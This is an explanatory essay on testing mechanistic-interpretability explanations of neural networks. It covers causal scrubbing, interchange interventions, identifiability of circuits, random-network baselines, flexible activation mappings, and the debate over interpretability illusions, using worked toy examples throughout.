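The experimenters preferred the last version to the one that scored 91%. Leaving four heads intact protects the score because the account then includes almost no claim about what they do. An account in which everything matters permits no replacements and always scores 100%, so a score means little unless we know how much the account specifies.

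We can also test causal scrubbing on a program whose correct account we already know. Suppose a program adds four digits in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3, and we write one account for each of the 24 possible orders. With 10,000 resamplings per account, causal scrubbing gives essentially no error for the true order or for the one that only swaps x0 and x1, which is the same calculation. For the others, the error grows with the number of additions the account gets wrong. The method works as hoped here, although in general it can't distinguish accounts whose steps have identical inputs and outputs.

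### Errors that cancel

The program that adds four digits makes no mistakes. If a network's loss is zero on every example, scrubbing can't lower it, so any harmful replacement raises the average loss. In a network that makes mistakes, some replacements can do damage while others accidentally fix errors, and these effects can cancel out in the average.

In the simplest example, the task is to compute the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network instead always returns the first bit. To test the incorrect account that it returns the second bit, scrubbing keeps the second bit of each reference input and draws the first at random.

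| Input | Correct answer | Original error | Average scrubbed error | Average difference per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing leaves the average error unchanged at 0.5, so the account passes, even though the formula for loss recovered gives 0/0 (shuffling the answers also gives an error of 0.5). The last column averages the absolute difference between the original and scrubbed errors on each run. This average is 0.5, but it would be 0 for a correct account.

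The XOR network does no better than chance, so one might dismiss the example as a freak. But the same thing can happen in a network that has learned most of its task. Suppose a network adds up several digits and a final number that is either +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A wrong account leaves out the final number. Scrubbing redraws that number at random, with these results:

- Half the time the new number equals the old one, and the error stays at 2.
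- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which lowers the output by 2 and makes it exactly right.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled answers give an error of about 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%. The difference per run is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, averaging 1, so comparing individual runs would again reveal the problem.

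A false account can even make a network look better than it is. Imagine a guessing game in which half the rounds are easy and half are hard, and the network cannot work out the answer in either. A right guess earns 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, a wrong guess loses 1 point in an easy round and 20 in a hard one, and passing scores 0. The network guesses in easy rounds, where it is right half the time and averages 0.5 points, and passes in hard ones, so its overall average is 0.25.

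Now consider an account on which the network guesses in easy rounds but gives the right answer in hard ones. When scrubbing a hard round, the experimenter draws a replacement from all the rounds that should produce that right answer under the account. Half of these are easy rounds in which the network guessed it. The scrubbed network therefore answers half the hard rounds correctly and averages 5 points in them. Its average in easy rounds falls to 0.25, because half its guesses turn into passes, but its overall average rises to about 2.6. The experimenter's choice of replacements introduced the right answers, which the network itself never had.

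### Features that coincide, and parts left out

Causal scrubbing also passes a wrong label if the right and wrong features coincide on the data. If the subjects are "key" and "keys", for example, the labels "plural subject" and "ends in s" permit the same replacements. Redwood Research notes that even an imperfect correlation makes the test easier to pass if it is strong.

This happened with the parenthesis checker. In an early version of the first claim, tested on its own, two of the heads checked only that the string contained equal numbers of each symbol. That version recovered 88%. Adding the check that the string opens with "(" raised the score to 93%. The two labels differ only on strings like ")(()", which have equal counts but start with the wrong symbol. An analyst can't tell from a score of 88% that the label needs correcting, and in this case the idea for the correction came from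 looking at what the heads wrote to the output.

The method also requires a dataset with enough interchangeable texts. An account might imply that two texts are interchangeable if the same first name appears at positions 12, 45 and 317, but a dataset may contain only one such text. The experimenter then has nothing to swap it with, and that part of the account goes untested.

An account can pass because it omits two parts whose effects cancel, as with faithfulness scores. Redwood Research's example is the heads in the indirect-object circuit that make the right name less likely. Suppose the parts an analyst has described give the right name a lead of 4 points. An omitted inhibitory head takes away 1 point and an omitted helper adds 1, so the network's lead is also 4. Scrubbing replaces the activations of both omitted parts with their activations from other sentences, where they act on other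 names. The lead is still 4, and the analyst concludes that the described parts are the whole mechanism.

The last kind of false pass comes from interference. When features share neurons, each adds some error to the others. Suppose the error has two parts that always rise and fall together. If each has variance 1, their sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, where the 2 comes from their correlation. If an account treats the parts as separate, the experimenter can draw them from different inputs, which removes the correlation and lowers the variance to 2. Scrubbing then makes the network more accurate, which can hide damage elsewhere.

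In the parenthesis checker, for example, one version of the claim about the third head scored 77%. The experimenters then split the signal the head receives at each position into four pieces and drew the pieces from separate inputs, keeping three consistent with the head's check and choosing the fourth freely. This made the account more specific, so its score should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose to 84%. They judged the rise illegitimate because mixing the inputs had suppressed signals that the original account failed to explain. A separate revision, which described more accurately how an earlier head spreads its attention, was a real improvement, but it also raised the score from 77% to 84%, so the experimenters could not have distinguished the two revisions by score alone.

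### Proposed remedies

The most direct way to avoid cancellation is to compare losses on individual examples. This gives 0.5 for the XOR account and 1 for the account that ignores the final number, where the average difference was 0.

The per-example difference also penalises accounts for leaving out noise. Suppose a network adds its digits correctly, except that interference makes the answer 2 too high on half the inputs, with no useful pattern. An analyst correctly says that the network adds the digits and that the rest is noise. The average error is 1 both before and after scrubbing. But scrubbing moves the errors to different inputs, so the original and scrubbed errors differ by 2 half the time, and the per-example difference is 1, the same as for the false account in the earlier sum.

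Whether this is a flaw depends on what the account is for. If the aim is to predict whether the same mechanism will work on new data, explaining random errors adds little, and a test that required such an explanation would reject useful accounts. The errors matter too if the aim is to predict what the network will do on a particular input. Redwood Research used the average loss in its published results, mostly for the first reason.

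A stricter alternative uses the worst replacement the account permits instead of a random one. In the XOR example, the worst permitted swap gives an error of 1 on every input, up from 0.5. In the sum with the offset, the error rises from 2 to 3. However, the error for the noisy but correctly explained sum also rises, from 1 to 2, so this remedy has the same weakness as the first. A maximum is also harder to use for improving an account, because it depends on a few bad cases and is a weaker measure of how wrong the account is overall.

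Redwood Research was more hopeful about using an adversary, a person or program that tries to refine the account. The adversary adds distinctions to the account, and the experimenter makes only the replacements that both the original account and the added distinctions allow. If the score changes a lot, the original account left out something that matters.

This works on the XOR example. The adversary adds that the inputs 01 and 11 are different, which rules out swaps between them but still allows swaps between 00 and 10. The network is still wrong on 01 and 11, and it is now also wrong half the time on 00 and 10, which it used to get right. The average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the account fails. An adversary would also have stopped the experimenters from drawing the four pieces of the third head's signal from different inputs, and the score would have returned to 77%.

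Adversarial grouping doesn't catch every faulty account. In the sum with the offset, however the adversary groups the inputs, replacing +1 with −1 within a group is exactly as likely as the reverse, so the gains and losses still balance and the average error stays at 2. Catching this account requires looking at individual examples or choosing the direction of each swap.

A deeper difficulty is that the adversary may want to redraw the network's graph. Two graphs can compute the same function through steps so different that no one knows how to combine the accounts built on them. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls the freedom to redraw graphs "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". Analysts can't easily give up this freedom, because they need it to express most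 accounts of real networks.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not change the model's output, while *interchange interventions* also test replacements that should. The experimenter patches an activation from one input into a run on another, makes the matching change in the interpretation graph, and checks whether the model and the graph now give the same output.

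In the example with three numbers, we can run the network on (1, 2, 9), where the answer is "false", and patch in A's activation from (8, 0, 4). According to the account, A's check now succeeds and the answer should become "true". If the network's answer doesn't change, something in the account is wrong. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because A's check gives different results on the two inputs.

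Interchange interventions also expose the cancelling errors described above, since they compare the network's output with the account's. The XOR account fails before the experimenter patches anything, because on the input 01 the network returns 0 and the account gives 1.

On the other hand, the parts that the account leaves out normally keep running on the original input, so they can still supply information that the account doesn't mention. Causal scrubbing would replace their activations and reveal the dependence. Each method therefore accepts some accounts that the other rejects. In the discussion under Redwood Research's post, a reader asked whether one could also test replacements that ought to change behaviour. The reply was that such replacements might put the network into a state it never normally reaches, which could make a correct account fail.

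Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, bring the two methods, activation patching and ablation into one mathematical framework. They treat each as a test of whether a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more complicated one. The framework clarifies what each test assumes, but researchers still have to supply the account to be tested. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to this line of work, calls it a clear limitation that the researcher has to choose which parts of the network to match with which parts of the simple model. A researcher who chooses poorly can miss a structure that is really there.

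### What the percentages mean

A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote in a comment that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He was no longer sure whether a low percentage meant that an account was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. He would have been inclined to accept an account that scored 95%, but the actual scores were lower, and he could not tell whether the explanations were good enough to use in AI safety or too incomplete to be useful.

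He suggested judging accounts by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Loss recovered could still guide the search for an account, just as developers train language models to predict text but judge them by how well they write.

In a later review he was more pessimistic. He still considered loss recovered by far the most reasonable measure of how much an account explains, and he accepted its low scores as accurate. The method had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had described. Variengien, one of the researchers behind the indirect-object circuit, had also scrubbed that circuit, replacing the attention heads outside it but leaving all the MLPs unchanged. Shlegeris called the results mediocre. He believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation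 of a model beyond toy scale, and Redwood Research gave up interpretability work within months, partly because of these findings. By then he wanted researchers who use a model's internals to skip measures of faithfulness and show that their techniques help with a practical task.

Another researcher replied that people had used causal scrubbing with reasonable success on very small models. He had written his own version to check published accounts of networks that do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), and those accounts held up well. Two others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of interpretability puzzles. He agreed, though, that people avoid the method partly because it keeps giving poor results for their explanations.

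The two positions are compatible, because Shlegeris denied only that anyone had explained a model beyond toy scale very faithfully. But small size doesn't guarantee a good score. The parenthesis checker is tiny and does a single task, yet its full account recovered only 72%. The circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models also fell short of causal scrubbing's standard, even though those models were designed to be readable.

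## Different explanations that pass the same test

If two different accounts make the same prediction for every run in a test, no way of scoring the runs can separate them. Even comparing individual examples, which often reveals errors that cancel in an average, doesn't help. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data could in principle single out its value. Similarly, a test identifies an explanation if no incompatible explanation passes it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

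### Same outputs, different steps

Two procedures are *extensionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input considered, even if their intermediate steps differ. Suppose part of a network takes two numbers from 1 to 9, x0 and x1, and computes whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1, but an analyst claims it computes whether x0 is greater than x1. Both rules give the same answer for every pair, so the analyst's claim gets a perfect score on any test that treats this part of the network as a single step.

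The equivalence can fail on other inputs. If x0 is 1 and x1 is −1, then x0 is greater than x1, but 1/x0 is also greater than 1/x1, so the network outputs "no" where the account predicts "yes".

Sorting is a more familiar example. Mergesort sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves. Quicksort picks one number, divides the others into those smaller and those larger, and sorts each group. The explanation "this part sorts the list" passes the test whichever method the network uses, so passing is not evidence for one method over the other.

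Shlegeris points out that causal scrubbing can often distinguish such procedures if the account names the intermediate steps. Suppose the network uses quicksort but the analyst explains it as mergesort. The analyst has found a part that holds the numbers smaller than the first one and labelled it "first half, sorted". The lists (3, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 1, 5, 6) begin with the same two numbers, so the account permits swapping this part's contents between them. But the part holds 1 and 2 for the first list and only 1 for the second. After the swap, the network is missing the 2 when it sorts the first list, so its output is wrong.

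An account that names the steps can still pass a swap test when it is wrong. Suppose the analyst of the first network adds that it stores x0, when it really stores 1/x0. Each value determines the other, so the account permits exactly the same swaps as a correct one would. Steering would expose the mistake. If the account were right, adding a fixed amount to the stored value would make the network more likely to answer that x0 is greater, but it will actually make that answer less likely.

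### Two pathways to one answer

Redundant parts, like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit, also make circuits hard to identify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X.

The possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both, or neither. To test each one for sufficiency, the experimenter sets everything outside it to zero. If the circuit is {A}, then B becomes 0 and Y equals A, which equals X. The same reasoning applies to {B}. For {A, B}, there is nothing to set to zero. All three reproduce the output perfectly. The empty circuit fails because it gives 0 when X is 1.

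Analysts often prefer the smallest circuit that works. Here they would reject {A, B}, the only complete description, and be left with a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B would leave the network unchanged, so they can't break the tie with any rule that treats A and B alike.

Setting A and B to zero one at a time does settle the matter. Each circuit implies a prediction, because anything outside it should make no difference. These are the outputs when X is 1:

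| | No change | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every column. The paper's version sets the parts to 1 when X is 0, and again only {A, B} matches. Both versions are interchange interventions, because they give a part the value it takes on the other input.

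Removing either part alone leaves the output unchanged, as with the two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues describe. The experimenter therefore has to compare the network's behavior with each account's prediction, rather than just check whether a removal makes the output worse.

Adding interventions can only reduce the number of accounts that predict every result correctly. In this example it is obvious which interventions to add, but in a large network a second pathway might be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

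### Explanations of untrained networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs.

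*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had not learned anything.

The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes don't intervene on the network, but the results show that a weak comparison can mislead. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, judged the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain that information, since much of it is already in the numbers that first represent each token, and it survives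 passing through random layers.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of randomised networks. If none of 20 does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The same check would work for intervention tests. A score of 95% means little if the same procedure also finds accounts that score 95% in networks that have learned nothing.

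The paper calls this a low bar, and meeting it doesn't solve the problem of the two pathways, because a trained network can clearly beat its random copies even when the test can't distinguish {A} from {B}.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues measured how many explanations can pass the same test in practice. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

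They searched in two ways. In the first, they tested every possible circuit by removing everything outside it and running what was left. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right. They then interpreted each of these 85 layer by layer, looking for ways to divide a neuron's activations into "0" and "1" so that the neuron behaved like a logic gate acting on the neurons before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

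The other search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps, using interchange interventions as the test. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One starts by checking whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are. Another starts by checking whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is. The first algorithm's checks give the same results for 01 and 10, but the second's do not, so the two differ on whether the network still distinguishes those inputs at that point. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

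If exactly one of those 159 explanations were right, and no other evidence favoured any of them, each would have about a 0.6% chance of being right, even with a perfect score.

The totals partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues counted. They counted a circuit and the same circuit with one idle neuron added as two, and did the same with interpretations that differ in a single gate. But the first search missed any interpretation that spreads one gate over several neurons. Two different algorithms achieved perfect scores regardless of these choices.

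They repeated the experiment with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the networks grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the algorithm search, and none did in the circuit search. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

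It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which are much larger and learn many tasks at once. Training a small network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because fewer neurons were spare, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. The earlier layers were too big to search, but any working circuit there could be joined to each of the 3,209. I think this makes it risky to assume that the problem disappears with size, but it is far from showing that a typical explanation of a language model has thousands of equally good alternatives.

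### Mappings that can fit anything

To test whether a network stores some variable, the experimenter needs a mapping from activations to the variable's values. Philosophers met this problem long before modern neural networks, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts an early answer, which required only that some mapping exist under which the system's states followed the steps of the computation. Many philosophers concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that this requirement was too easy to satisfy.

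One of their examples shows how a mapping can supply a missing step. The task is to check whether two bits match, check whether another two match, and then say whether the two checks agree. Suppose a system stores only the result of the first check and the final answer. The second result can still be recovered, because it is the same as the final answer if the first check succeeded and the opposite if it failed. One can therefore describe the system as storing both results, and it will respond to the corresponding interventions as that description predicts.

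Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied how far such redescription can go. They used a version of the interchange test that works as follows:

1. A reversible function φ converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the account.
2. The experimenter replaces those numbers with their values from a run on another input.
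3. The inverse of φ converts the result back into activations, and the network continues from there.
4. The experimenter checks whether the output is the one that the account predicts.

The experimenter trains φ to make the outputs match. The score is the share of new test cases on which the outputs match.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that some setting of each layer can produce each possible output. φ can then work like an enormous lookup table that identifies which inputs the numbers came from and converts those numbers into activations that produce the required answer. The perfect score comes from information about the network and the algorithm built into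 φ, so it isn't evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments included some that don't. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the indirect-object task. In their account, the model tracks whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the larger two of the four model sizes learned the task. With a flexible, non-linear φ, the account still matched all four sizes, and it matched them perfectly before training, when their weights were random.

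They also tested small networks on a version of the matching task described above. A flexible φ reached over 80% accuracy even with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Training did not always find a φ that worked. In one account of the matching task, the network begins by copying its first input. This account's score stayed at around 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their most flexible φ was not flexible enough. An experimenter may fail to find a perfect mapping even when one has been proven to exist, so the test can still reject some accounts in practice.

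### Restricting the mapping

The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already require φ to be linear, so that each new number is a weighted sum of the activations. That restriction rules out the redescription of the matching task, because no weighted sum of the first result and the final answer gives the second result. It also helped with the language models. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

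But a linear test will reject a correct account if the network stores the variable in a non-linear way, and there is growing evidence that some networks do. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring the linear results. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, proposes using linguistic theory to decide which mappings are acceptable. That would at least stop an experimenter from allowing more kinds of mapping until an account passed.

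Even linear mappings can create a connection that the network doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The neuron's value might be 3 for "woman" and −3 for "man". A separate direction controls the verb, where positive values give "are" and negative values give "is". Both subjects are singular, so the value along this direction might be −1 for each.

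Now suppose the experimenter patches along a direction halfway between these two, from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter". The runs differ by 6 on the gender neuron, so the patch adds 3 to the gender neuron and 3 to the verb direction, raising the latter from −1 to 2. The model now writes "are", as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb was plural.

The numbers here are invented, and an ordinary run would show that this particular account is wrong, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. But *Parasite Features* also reports such false connections in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition that used linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. The upstream error here is a wrong connection. Both directions are real, and their labels may be correct, but the connection between them comes from the experimenter's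 mapping.

### Widening the test

Another response is to keep the mapping flexible and make the test harder. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if φ had memorised how to handle particular names. But when both sets used the same names, φ did well on test cases it had not seen in training. Testing on held-out examples is therefore not enough if they resemble the training examples too closely.

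More varied interventions also help, as setting A and B to zero did in the two-pathway example. But each kind of intervention needs enough runs to give a reliable result, so if the total number of runs is fixed, testing more kinds makes each result less reliable.

Testing an account of a network on a finite set of inputs cannot show that it holds on other inputs without further assumptions. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online discussion, points out that if an account is valid for a network on inputs 1 to n, one can always define another network that gives the same outputs on those inputs but violates the account on input n + 1. The discussion treats this as unsurprising, and real networks may seldom behave this way, but that is an assumption for which the test gives no evidence.

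### When several explanations are acceptable

An explanation also may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. These describe the world in terms of different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists can use either without deciding which is true. On this view, an account of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

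Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue that the question of which computation a system performs is best studied together with prediction and generalisation. Someone who believes there is one true algorithm can accept this as a practical standard, but still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives before claiming to have found it.

Having several explanations is harmless if they agree on everything their users will rely on. Someone who only wants to know which of two positive numbers the network will label as greater doesn't need to know whether it compares the numbers or their reciprocals. The choice matters if negative numbers appear or if someone steers the stored value. Testing an explanation only on positive numbers doesn't provide enough evidence to claim that it holds for all numbers.

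In the two-pathway example, choosing {A} as the explanation would leave out B. An engineer who trusted that account might delete A to stop the network from ever outputting 1, but B would still produce that output, even though the account had predicted every output correctly before the deletion. It would be safer to report that either pathway is enough on its own, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this approach when a test cannot distinguish between explanations.

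*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an account under all corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each of the account's variables. The account can still predict outputs, but an engineer who wants to edit or monitor a variable has a serious problem, because two accounts with the same score may point to different neurons.

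Before running the test, an experimenter can write down the most plausible rival explanations and look for an intervention where their predictions differ.

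## When the intervention changes what is being tested

An intervention test alters a network to check an explanation of how the original network works. This works only if the altered network still computes in much the same way. But an intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and the result may then reveal more about that state than about the normal mechanism.

An intervention that changes what is being tested can mislead in two ways. It may produce the predicted effect by a route the network doesn't normally use, so that a wrong account passes the test (a *false pass*). Or the rest of the network may compensate for the change, so that a correct account seems wrong (a *false failure*).

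### A patch that opens an unused route

Experimenters often patch only one direction in a component's activations. The patch changes the output only if the activations differ along that direction between the two inputs and later parts of the network respond to the change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources.

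Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, (u, w). The first, u, is 3 after "keys" and −3 after "key", but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, w, is 0 on every input, although each unit of it would add 2 points to the lead of "are" over "is". The component therefore plays no part in choosing the verb. Makelov and colleagues would call u *disconnected* and w *dormant*.

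We now patch from "keys" into "key" along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by (6, 0), and the patch splits this difference between the two numbers, as with the gender neuron in *Parasite Features*. It adds (3, 3), which changes the activation for "key" from (−3, 0) to (0, 3).

Since w is now 3, the lead of "are" rises by 6 points, as it would if the diagonal encoded a plural subject. But patching u alone doesn't change the output, because nothing reads u, and neither does patching w alone, because it replaces 0 with 0. Patching the whole component gives (3, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged. Only the diagonal patch changes the output, and it does so by setting w to a value that no input produces.

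Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the output as the account predicts. The direction was supposed to encode which of the two names comes first. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which the original circuit analysis had found unimportant, and measured how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each patch removed.

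| What they patched | Lead removed (layer-8 MLP) | Lead removed (running list after layer 8) |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the learned direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The last column shows results for the residual stream, the list of numbers that all components write to. The learned direction there kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and it closely matched the direction that later attention heads use to choose a name.

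Such false directions are probably common in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 internal values but compresses them into 768 before writing its output, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Whatever information the MLP receives, some of these dimensions will vary with it. There will also be a dormant direction that could write the required signal, even if the MLP never does. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

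### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations normally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part is a normal part of a network's geometry. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects directions that everyone accepts.

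Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. It copies an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The third value clearly carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along the remainder from an input of 5 into a run on 1, the output was only 1.8, whereas patching along the full direction gives 5.

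This result holds only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the patched hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller. But the toy network's supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because both directions have the same remainder. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is sound, and the results from GPT-2 are better evidence.

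Wu and colleagues object to those results too. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that several components usually share a signal, so a component still matters if patching it removes nearly half the lead. Whether this case counts as a false pass therefore depends on the score, because an account that located name order in this MLP would do fairly well on the change in the lead and very poorly on the number of changed answers.

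In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give the wrong location for a landmark. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues fairly point out that such a direction may encode nothing more general than "return the other prompt's answer".

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order and changed about 70% of answers when they intervened in the residual stream, but only 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to describe the MLP direction. On one reading, the component in the two-number example stores plurality twice, along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and the opposite diagonal (1, −1)/√2. Patching the first adds 6 points to the lead and patching the second subtracts 6, so the two normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this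 reading but consider it unlikely because it would require nearly perfect cancellation in many MLPs, including ones with random weights.

Later researchers have treated the risk as real but have not settled the dispute. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for example, follows the advice of Makelov and colleagues to patch in the residual stream. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask more generally how patching part of a state can change the output more than patching all of it.

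If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part provably add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the lead, while patching the whole state increased the lead by 8%, so patching everything except that direction should increase it by about 55%. The approximation is most accurate for small changes.

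DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only this objective, training DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input. This removed most of the excess in the last state before the output across fourteen models. They also found excesses at most of the earlier residual-stream locations they tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Patching in the residual stream is therefore not enough to prevent an inflated result.

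### How often interventions leave the normal range

Interventions other than the diagonal patch can also move an activation outside the range that inputs normally produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such an activation divergent.

Some divergence from normal activations is nearly unavoidable. Suppose a network's activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of single coordinates eventually produces a point outside the original shape, unless that shape is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

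They also measured divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two kinds of input, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. In all three, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than normal ones differed from each other. This shows that divergence is common, but not that it often leads to wrong conclusions.

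Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If the unusual part of an activation has no effect on the output, it can't undermine a claim about the output, though it could still undermine a claim about what happens inside later layers. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. Changing the value from 5 to 1 might create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but those layers would respond the same way.

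Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers "A" if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs makes the network answer "A", as the experimenter would hope, but through the third unit, which no natural input activates.

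The same patch can have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered activation still produces "A" in some contexts, but in others it produces a third answer, "C", which an unaltered input would not produce there. An experimenter who tested only the first set of contexts would consider the intervention safe.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second objective to DAS training. If a patch should produce an activation that means "plural" and "past tense", they average the natural activations of inputs with both properties and penalize any difference between the patched activation and that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less successful. In an artificial classification task, a modified version that trained on the penalty alone reduced the measured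 divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while success rates stayed above 99%. This version also worked better on classes outside the training set.

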